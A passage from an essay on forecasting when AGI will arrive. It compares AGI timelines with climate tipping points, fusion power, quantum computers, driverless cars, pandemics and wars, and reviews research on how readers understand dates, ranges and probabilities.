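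| What they changed | Estimated tipping date |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint only | Moves by up to 70 years |
| Temperature dataset only | From this century to the 3000s |
| Both | From this century to beyond 4700 |
| 200 versions of one dataset, to allow for measurement error | A range of thousands of years, with almost a quarter "never" in some cases |

Longer and better records could fix some of the data problems, though perhaps only after hundreds of years.

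This argument does not show that the AMOC is safe. Ben-Yami and colleagues think the evidence that it has become less stable is much more robust than any predicted date of collapse, because it requires fewer assumptions. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds a loss of stability in both observations and climate models, and suggests that the AMOC could tip much earlier than the models indicate. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the flow of fresh water at the southern edge of the Atlantic. So scientists can have good evidence that a collapse is getting closer without being able to predict when it will happen.

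Other researchers still give dates. In *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024) place a possible collapse between 2040 and 2065. This overlaps with Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's range, but the agreement is weak support unless the machine-learning method reliably predicts no tipping for systems that cannot tip. It may also be unclear whether a date refers to a partial or a full collapse. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, Lohmann (2025) used a simplified model in which the AMOC can collapse in stages, and found it hard to tell from warning signs which kind of collapse would follow, or when.

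Most of the uncertainty about the AMOC comes from ignorance about whether it has a tipping point within reach and how close that point is. Human choices about emissions also matter, as does chance, since a run of random disturbances could tip it early.

Of the four cases, climate tipping points are the most like AGI. AGI forecasters extend the trend in an indirect measure, such as the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, towards a threshold that nobody has located. Some of their models also assume that the threshold exists and that AI will reach it. For example, a model with superexponential growth gives an arrival date for an Automated Coder however high the capability requirement is set. Modellers could adapt Ben-Yami and colleagues' test by simulating histories in which AI stalls short of AGI and counting how often their method still predicts an arrival date.

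The objections about data apply less strongly to AGI. Researchers can test AI directly on many of the tasks that matter, and new results arrive within months rather than centuries. For example, METR's estimate revealed a possible fault in the AI Futures Project's August model before the end of November. AGI also differs from an AMOC collapse because companies are trying to bring it about, so they will look for ways around any obstacle.

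## Comparison with other technologies, pandemics and wars

Companies are trying to build AGI, just as other companies and governments have tried to build fusion power stations, quantum computers and driverless cars. For some technologies, researchers have decades of yearly cost data, so they can test thousands of forecasts instead of a single predicted date.

### Forecasting a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. At each past date, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

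Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

```
y(t)  =  y(t−1)  +  μ  +  n(t)
```

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year leaves all later costs higher than they would have been. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error is proportional to:

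```
τ  +  τ²/m
```

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the drift. If the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead, and the second is larger beyond that.

The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon at about this rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched these larger errors by assuming that good years tend to follow good years. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

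They then forecast the price of solar panels, which was 82 cents per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. For 2026, their formula gives a median of 22 cents and an 80% interval of 7 to 68 cents, in 2013 dollars. According to a TechSpot headline from September 2026, the price had fallen to 12 cents, or about 8 cents in 2013 dollars, which is just inside the lower end of the interval.

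This record probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide whether its costs were falling, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They note that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

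### From a trend to a date

Forecasting AGI's arrival means predicting when a trend will cross a threshold, which is harder than predicting the trend. Farmer and Lafond give an example in which solar competes with a technology that costs a third as much in 2013 and has no upward or downward trend. If the rival's price stays exactly constant, their formula gives these chances that solar is cheaper:

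| Year | Chance that solar is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% |
| 2024 | 50% |
| 2030 | 72% |
| 2045 | 90% |

The 10% date is 6 years before the median and the 90% date is 21 years after it, even though the model's errors in the logarithm of the price are symmetrical. The dates are skewed because the price becomes more uncertain further into the future. AGI forecasts could therefore be right-skewed even if nobody expected investment to slow down.

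This forecaster at least knows the threshold, which is the rival's price. If they knew only that the rival cost between a half and a tenth as much as solar, the median date could be anywhere from 2020 to 2036. More data on solar prices would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about the rival's price. AGI forecasters have the same problem with their own thresholds.

### Fusion power

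Fusion power has repeatedly failed to arrive on time. At a 1955 conference, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that controlled fusion energy would be achieved within two decades. When reporters at the next conference asked him how many years were left, he answered "twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems. *50 Years of Controlled Nuclear Fusion in the European Union* (Vandenplas and Wolf, 2008) contrasts Bhabha's prediction with a 1956 article by the physicist R. F. Post, who wrote that some physicists would call the problem impossible. A 1968 article reprinted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* had the heading "Power within 30 years".

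No fusion power station existed by 1975 or 1998, and none exists now. But Bhabha had predicted only a method for releasing fusion energy, and the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, considers his forecast true "in some sense" because within twenty years researchers could confine hot plasma and detect neutrons from it.

The "net energy" that the US National Ignition Facility achieved in 2022 is similarly ambiguous. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) explains that the reaction released 3.15 megajoules, more than the laser energy that reached the fuel. But the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity, 134 times what the reaction released.

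Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, fitted a curve to statements in 45 texts to see how the expected wait had changed. Adding each wait to the year gives the date that people expected:

| Around | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

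The expected date for fusion slipped by 29 years in the first two decades and then stopped slipping. These figures are rough, partly because Takeda and colleagues counted the joke that fusion is "always 30 years away" as a 30-year estimate.

Construction schedules have slipped too. ITER, a large international fusion experiment in France, was at various times due to start operating in 2016, 2019, 2020 and 2025 before managers moved the date to 2034, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the delays to the pandemic, faulty components, over-optimistic planning and the difficulty of building parts that nobody had built before. The size of the latest delay depends on the milestone. The 2025 target was for a brief test of an incomplete machine, and the machine due to start in 2034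 will be more complete. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel most reactors would use, slipped by only four years, from 2035 to 2039.

Private fusion companies expect to be faster. Shankland wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (August 2026) that Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to start operating its demonstration machine within months. The company's head expects fusion to supply the US grid in the early 2030s, according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). Another company, Helion, is aiming for 2028. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told reporters that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s but that a commercial reactor is more likely around mid-century.

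In an industry survey of 56 companies, 71% expected commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s. The figure in the 2025 survey was 84%, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*, so confidence seems to have fallen in the past year. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) describes the 71% as growing confidence because just over two-thirds gave a similar answer in 2021. The companies' dates also depend on money they may not get, since their funding needs in 2025 added up to $77 billion, eight times what investors had committed.

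People who doubt that AGI is close can point to a similar history. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But unlike fusion forecasts, recent AGI forecasts have moved earlier. The fall in Metaculus's average wait, for example, moved the implied date about 40 years earlier. Fusion's early record is a good reason to distrust an enthusiast's confident date, but weak evidence that AGI's date will keep slipping.

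### A quantum computer that can break encryption

Much of the internet's security relies on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. RSA-2048, for example, is secure only as long as nobody can find the prime factors of a 617-digit number. A large enough quantum computer could find them, and experts can state in advance what would count as success.

Since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed experts on the chance that someone will build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in under 24 hours. The figures below come from Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, and Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*:

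| Horizon | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 19–34% | 28–49% |
| 15 years | – | 51–70% |

Respondents choose a band, such as 30–70%, and the low and high figures in these ranges come from reading those bands pessimistically or optimistically. The same answers put the median about 15 years away on one reading and 10 on the other, so the ranges do not show how much the experts disagree.

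PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026) criticises the survey because only 26 experts took part, down from 32 the year before, and none were based in China. Its suggestion that two or three people changing bands could produce a headline-grabbing jump seems exaggerated. One person moving from the band that ends at 30% to the one that ends at 70% raises the high average by only 1.5 points, so a 15-point rise would take about ten such moves. A change in who answered could still account for part of the rise.

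A stronger criticism is that the survey went out of date within weeks. In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By May 2025 the estimate was below one million, and by early 2026 one design needed fewer than 100,000 under aggressive assumptions. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that the best machines of 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200 qubits. Theorists cut the requirement 200-fold without anyone building a larger machine, so a forecaster who tracked only the size of quantum computers would have missed the change.

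The newest estimates are not always comparable. Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*, reports that the company of that name calculated it would need 22,593 "cat qubits", which are designed to resist certain errors. But its machine would take three days, which exceeds the survey's 24-hour limit.

Some people now expect a code-breaking machine much sooner than the survey suggests. In April 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned that hardware experts expect one by around 2029 (Ivezic, 2026, *Aaronson Warns*).

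AGI's requirements may be falling in a similar way, as researchers find methods that need less computing power. But quantum theorists can calculate how large a machine a given method needs before anyone builds it. No such calculation exists for AGI, so forecasters cannot measure how far current systems fall short.

### Driverless cars

In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo launched a paid taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, at first with safety drivers, and began offering the public rides without them in October 2020. If the 2020 service counts as fulfilling Brin's prediction, he was about three years too early.

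Wide use has taken much longer. By April 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, or about one for every 1,400 Americans. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla launched a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

A driverless car has to handle rare situations safely, and a company that succeeds in one city still needs vehicles, maintenance and permission to operate in the next. AGI could also meet a technical definition years before it does most work. The delay might be shorter for office work, because companies can copy software much faster than build cars, but just as long for physical jobs. A forecaster should therefore give separate dates for the first system and for wide use.

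### Pandemics and wars

Pandemics and wars have happened many times, and nobody expects the next one on a particular date. Forecasters usually give a yearly probability instead.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, published in 2021, Marco Marani and colleagues used about 400 years of records to estimate how often severe epidemics occur. They put the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 flu at 0.3% to 1.9%, depending on the period. Over 30 years, that is a chance of 9% to 44%. They also warned that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could rise as much as threefold in the coming decades.

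Wars between great powers are rarer and harder to count. The economist John Maynard Keynes used a European war as an example of an event with no calculable probability. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, from 2018, covers 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Their timing fits a constant rate of about one every two years. Two of the 95 were world wars, which is a rate of 1.1% a year over the 181 years. Because there are only two cases, the 95% range for that rate is wide, from 0.1% to 4%.

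The long peace since 1945 does little to narrow the range. If the chance of a world war starting is 1.1% a year, there is a 41% chance of going 81 years without one. Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

### Whether AGI has a yearly probability

Any forecast curve can be turned into yearly probabilities, including one for AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve for AI that matches top experts implies these average chances per year, assuming AGI has not arrived earlier:

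| Period | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 10% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 10% |
| January 2037 to the end of 2050 | At most 6% |

A constant 12% chance each year would match Kokotajlo's curve to within about four percentage points at the end of each of the first three periods. But it would reach 90% in 2043, while his curve reaches 90% after 2050. A single yearly figure is a fair summary of the curve for the next decade, but not for the later dates.

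The larger problem is that AGI's hazard rate can change quickly. Suppose each doubling of research effort has a 5% chance of producing AGI. If effort doubles every two years, the chance is 2.5% a year. If investment grows until effort doubles every six months, the chance rises to 9.8% a year, even though AGI is no easier to build. Tom Davidson likewise estimated a higher chance of AGI by 2036 when he measured attempts to build it by growth in computing power rather than by calendar years.

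AI can also raise the yearly chance of AGI by speeding up research. If AI doubles the pace of progress, as METR estimated had roughly happened at Anthropic, researchers get through twice as many steps in a year, and the yearly chance nearly doubles. It can keep rising if better AI speeds up research further. A crash in investment would lower it. The rates of pandemics and wars also change, but usually over decades.

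Yearly probabilities can still work for AGI if the forecaster gives a separate one for each year and states the conditions, such as "a 10% chance in 2027, if investment continues to grow". A government can use such a forecast to judge how urgent its preparations are. A forecaster who instead gives "a 10% chance each year" wrongly implies that the rate will stay the same.

### The cases side by side

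The last row of this table names the cases that AGI most resembles in each respect.

| Event | Past cases | Is the cause understood? | Does waiting change the odds? | Can people alter the date? | Is the event sharply defined? | Natural forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI** | None agreed | Disputed | Yes, in both directions | Yes | No | Chance by several dates, with conditions |
| Impact of asteroid 2024 YR4 | Many tracked orbits | Precisely | No, but observations do | Perhaps, by deflecting it | Yes | One probability for a known date |
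| Parkfield earthquake | Seven | In outline | Disputed | No | Mostly | Chance over decades |
| Eruption of T Coronae Borealis | Two certain, two probable | Well | Yes, in both directions | No | Yes | Wide range of dates |
| Collapse of the Atlantic circulation | None since measurements began | Partly disputed | Yes, if warming continues | Yes, through emissions | Partly | Risk under each emissions path |
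| Commercial fusion power | None | Physics yes, engineering partly | Yes, in both directions | Yes | Only if the forecaster specifies the plant | Range of dates for each milestone |
| Quantum computer that breaks RSA-2048 | None | Yes, but the size needed keeps falling | Yes, in both directions | Yes | Yes | Chance by several dates |
| Driverless cars in wide use | Local services only | Largely | Yes, in both directions | Yes | No | Date for each level of use |
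| Pandemic on the scale of 1918 | Many smaller, one this large | In outline | Very little | Partly | Yes, with a set death rate | Yearly probability |
| World war | Two | Disputed | Little evidence | Yes | Mostly | Yearly probability |
| **AGI most resembles** | Fusion, quantum computer, Atlantic circulation | Atlantic circulation, world war | T Coronae Borealis, the three technologies | The three technologies | Driverless cars | Quantum computer |

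"In both directions" means that the odds rise with progress and fall as time passes without the event. People can also respond to a delay in AGI or the other technologies by spending more or giving up, which they can't do for a nova.

Forecasts of quantum computers are the best overall model for stating an AGI forecast, because experts give probabilities for several horizons and use one exact test of success. AGI forecasters can easily give probabilities for several horizons too. Setting an exact test is harder, because any such test, such as Metaculus's four conditions, may leave out abilities that other people consider essential to AGI.

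## Experiments on how people read dates, ranges and probabilities

Giving probabilities for several time horizons helps only if readers understand them. Many communicators also fear that admitting a wide range will make readers trust them less. Psychologists have studied both questions, mostly with statistics about unemployment, migration, COVID-19 and the weather, so their results apply to AGI only by analogy.

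### Whether a range costs trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming, in one of three versions assigned at random. For unemployment, one version gave only the estimate of 1,484,000 people, another added a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the third instead added a sentence saying the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

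On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. The effects below pool the four online experiments and are given in *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers.

| Compared with the number alone | Adding a range | Adding a sentence |
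|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 puts the average reader of the range at about the 44th percentile of trust among people who saw the number alone, and an effect of −0.55 puts the average reader of the sentence at the 29th. The difference may not be due only to the use of words instead of numbers, because readers told that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" also don't learn by how much.

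A larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), found the same pattern with smaller effects. The researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence significantly lowered trust in the people who produced the number.

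Their second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, is closer to an AGI forecast because half the participants read a prediction. The prediction was 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the coming week, and some people also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. But the forecast covered only one week, so people could soon find out how accurate it was.

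Results from other researchers vary, but most show that communicating uncertainty has little effect on trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies had no significant result. Kerr and colleagues cite an exception: people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. Most of the 28 studies used fictitious situations without a real communicator, whereas many readers of an AGI forecast already have an opinion of the person or company behind it.

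How readers respond to uncertainty may also depend on its source. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among scientists had a small negative effect (d = −0.12). AGI forecasts involve both kinds of uncertainty, and leaving out the disagreement to gain a little credibility would mislead readers.

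Prior opinions could also affect how people react to uncertainty. In van der Bles and colleagues' fourth experiment, people's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted a migration figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty around it. However, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the reaction does depend on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. Readers who are sure that AGI is near may therefore react differently to the same range than readers who are sure it is far away.

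Admitting uncertainty also helps when a forecast changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested this with 800 people, using a fictitious statement by a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the findings later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had communicated uncertainty at the start. AGI forecasters revise their dates several times a year, so they have a lot to gain from stating a range before the first revision. But the confusion over *AI 2027* shows that a range won't protect forecasters if most readers never see it.

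### Whether readers notice how wide the range is

A range can be given without reducing readers' trust, either because they accept it or because they barely notice it. To test this, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range around the unemployment figure, which made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. But even the widest range stayed within 10% of the estimate, and few people know whether 142,000 is a large error in an unemployment figure. Dates are more familiar, so most readers can tell a 3-year range from a 30-year one, though they may not remember the range as well as the central date.

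Kerr and colleagues' prediction of COVID-19 deaths had a much wider range, with a top end 83% above the central figure. People who saw the range still rated the prediction as no more uncertain than people who saw only the central figure (3.9 and 4.0 out of 7). They may have assumed that any prediction is uncertain, since people who saw no range rated the prediction as more uncertain than a figure for the previous week. But a reader who assumes some uncertainty still doesn't know whether a date for AGI could be wrong by 2 years or by 20. None of these experiments tests Toby Ord's guess that almost everyone would take "four years" to mean three to five.

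In two of their experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that adding "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make people see it as more uncertain. "AGI around 2030" may therefore sound about as definite to readers as "AGI in 2030".

Leaving out the central figure can also reduce trust. In the third experiment, about 1,200 people read about a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Showing only the range significantly reduced trust in the number (d of about −0.36), but showing it beside the central figure did not. Writing "±99,000" also significantly reduced trust, although a similar format did not in the fourth experiment. AGI forecasters should probably give a median along with their range.

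If readers grasped how uncertain AGI's date is, they might trust the central date less than these experiments suggest. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people lost trust in a number entirely because of how uncertain they thought it was. They consider some loss of trust reasonable, because an uncertain number is a less reliable guide. A forecaster with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval spanning decades should want readers to put little weight on 2038.

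*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* notes that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. This tempts forecasters to be overconfident. A forecaster who gives a narrow range for AGI could gain influence for years before anyone can show that the range was too narrow.

Trust also matters less than good decisions. In the 2012 paper *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide, over many nights, whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty for ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. People planning for AGI can't learn from repeated practice as these participants could.

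### Words such as "likely"

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman, in *Value of Precision*, the general who wrote the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

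The UN's climate panel tries to avoid such misunderstandings by giving each term a fixed meaning. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. *On Individual Risk* (2014) lists these thresholds among its examples of how people state probabilities in public.

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the scale in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). Volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. Their answers differed from the official meanings even when they could see the scale. A follow-up in 24 countries, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), found that people read the words as closer to 50% than the panel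 intended. Printing the numerical range beside each word reduced the error.

Misreading words like "likely" can shift an AGI date by many years, because the late part of the cumulative probability curve is nearly flat. On Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, AI that matches top experts becomes "likely" on the panel's scale around the end of 2033, and "very likely" only after 2050. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean about 75% would put the second date at January 2037. Writers who use such words should put the number next to them.

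### Percentages and "1 in X"

Some people also misunderstand numerical probabilities. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) reports that 20% of participants in Germany and the US could not identify the biggest risk among 1%, 5% and 10%, and almost 30% could not do so among 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

The way people are asked to state a probability can also greatly change their answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For the full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. It later showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death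 by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The second answer implies that human extinction this century is less likely than a given baby becoming president. People may not have believed either answer before they were asked. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 1% or 5% because percentages usually describe fairly common events. If then asked for "1 in X" odds, the same person might write a number in the millions because that format brings lotteries to mind.

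The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which caused the difference. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about this. One suggested separating the two effects by giving some people rare events in percentages and others common events as "1 in X".

It is also unclear how much the same effect applies to experts. A member of the institute's staff, commenting personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller for superforecasters and for experts, most of whom had already thought about the risks. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. For instance, a thousandfold drop would reduce the experts' 3% estimate for AI-caused extinction to 0.003%. When Bouchard cited the result as evidence against the institute's later AI survey, Connacher Murphy replied that the result reflected the difficulty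 of measuring very low probabilities more than a general effect of wording.

Murphy's reply is a good reason not to expect AGI medians to shift by a factor near 750,000, because someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2038 can easily write "1 in 2". The risk of a large shift is greater when a forecaster has to state the chance of AGI within the next year or two.

Format also affects people who only read a probability. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". This does not contradict the extinction survey, where people had to choose the number themselves. The paper recommends giving both formats and avoiding comparisons of "1 in X" figures with different denominators. For AGI, "20 in 100 by 2031 and 45 in 100 by 2036" is therefore better than "1 in 5" followed by "1 in 2.2". However,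 *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency.

The same review describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they saw the chance of winds above 20 knots, and far more when they saw the chance of winds below 20 knots, although each number implies the other. Similarly, someone who has to finish a project before AGI arrives may do better with "a 20% chance that AGI arrives before you finish" than with a date for AGI.

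### What a comparison adds to a forecast

People talk about chance and ignorance differently. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (2016), Gülden Ülkümen, Craig Fox and Bertram Malle examined two years of *New York Times* articles and ran several experiments. Speakers tended to say "I am 90% sure" about things that someone could know, and "there is a 90% chance" about things that seemed random. Listeners inferred from "sure" that the speaker had reasoned about the particular case, and from "chance" that the speaker was relying on how often such things happen.

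Readers could therefore take "There is a 50% chance of AGI by 2038" to be based on a record of similar events, though no such record exists. The wording "I think AGI is as likely as not by 2038" makes it clearer that the estimate is a judgement.

The distinction also affects the probabilities that people give. In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (2017), David Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen found that people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% when an event seems knowable, and closer to the middle when it seems random. In one study, among people who agreed about the relative strength of two basketball teams, those who saw basketball as more random gave less extreme probabilities. In another, the researchers led participants to see the same kind of event as more knowable or more random, and their probabilities shifted accordingly. Seeing events as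 knowable helped people separate likely ones from unlikely ones, but could also make them overconfident.

Comparing AGI with an earthquake could have a similar effect. It presents AGI's timing as largely random, which might pull a reader's probabilities towards the middle and make research on timelines seem pointless. Comparing AGI with asteroid 2024 YR4 suggests that a few more observations will settle the question. The probabilities of these events may also influence readers, as the examples may have done in the extinction survey. A reader who has just learned that the asteroid's chance of impact peaked at 3.1% might find a 20% chance of AGI by 2031 surprisingly high, while one who has just read about new phones might find it low. These predictions are based on related experiments and would need to be tested for AGI.

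A writer can make a comparison less misleading by saying which feature it is meant to explain. "Like the nova T Coronae Borealis, AGI has a threshold that nobody has measured" is safer than "AGI is like a nova", because it doesn't imply that AGI has happened before. Clearer comparisons may still not change people's opinions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the extinction tournament, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

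### One forecast written four ways

The invented forecast from the start, with a median of 2038, could appear in any of these forms:

| Format | Wording |
|---|---|
| Single year | "AGI will arrive around 2038." |
| Two percentiles | "AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2029 and a 90% chance by the end of 2066." |
| Fixed years | "The chance of AGI is 20% by the end of 2031, 45% by the end of 2036 and 70% by the end of 2046." |
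| Comparison | "AGI is like the next big earthquake in California. It could come next year or decades from now." |

The evidence gives little support for stating only a single year, since "around" conveys almost no uncertainty and the forecaster gives 2038 itself only about a 3% chance. Naming the most likely year instead would cause another problem, because Karl Halvor Teigen and colleagues found in *What is a "likely" amount?* (2022) that people call the most typical value "likely" even when its probability is low.

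The evidence on readers' trust best supports reporting two percentiles, especially with the median beside them. Adamczewski recommends this format for the 2023 survey of AI researchers. He also offers a shorter version, that full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, his 20% and 80% dates. This version is easier to remember but leaves out the 40% chance that the date falls outside the range. Readers could take the two years as firm limits, which is how the announcement about the Atlantic circulation presented its 95% range.

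Fixed years suit people with a deadline, and the experiments on road salting and wind warnings support giving them the probability that their decision depends on. Readers need to understand that the 45% includes the earlier 20%. The forecaster should also mention the remaining 30%, including the 5% for "never", or the list will seem to end with AGI's arrival. AI researchers tend to give later dates when surveyed in this format, so the choice of format can affect the forecast itself.

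The earthquake comparison conveys that the date is very uncertain, but it contains no probabilities and wrongly suggests that AGI's hazard changes slowly. It works better alongside one of the numerical formats. A comparison that matches the probability avoids some of these problems. For example, in this forecast AGI by the end of 2031 is as likely as a randomly chosen weekday being a Monday.

Few experiments have tested how people read AGI dates. The closest mostly vary how researchers ask for a forecast. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, asked AI researchers and the public when AI might have subjective experience, and gave each person either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. Evidence on deep uncertainty is also thin. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that researchers know little about how to communicate uncertainty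 that is subjective and hard to quantify.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing each person one of the four versions at random, then asking for the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2031 and the chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2046. The forecaster's own answers are 20% and 30%, so the best format would be the one whose readers came closest to both.

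## Planning when the date, or even its probability, is unknown

Waiting for a narrower forecast of AGI's arrival before deciding what to do may not help. Toby Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AGI is upon us, and he writes in his Forethought essay that governments will by then have time only for "knee-jerk responses". Anyone who waits for a clear date before acting is in effect choosing to respond that way.

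Planners who want to act sooner disagree about how far to trust the probabilities. Ord plans with a single probability curve. Some decision theorists think nobody knows enough to justify a single curve, so they use a range of curves. Many policy analysts look for plans that don't require probabilities.

### Planning with one probability curve

People who have a probability curve usually choose the plan with the highest *expected value*, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. For a project that is useless once AGI has arrived:

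```
expected value  =  value if it finishes in time  ×  chance that it finishes in time
```

Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years therefore takes a fifth off the value of a five-year book. The invented forecaster with a median of 2038 gives the same chance for the next five years. On that forecaster's curve, slower projects lose more:

| Project pays off at the end of | Share of its value that it keeps | How many times better than an immediate project it must be |
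|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 2036 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 2046 | 30% | 3.3 |

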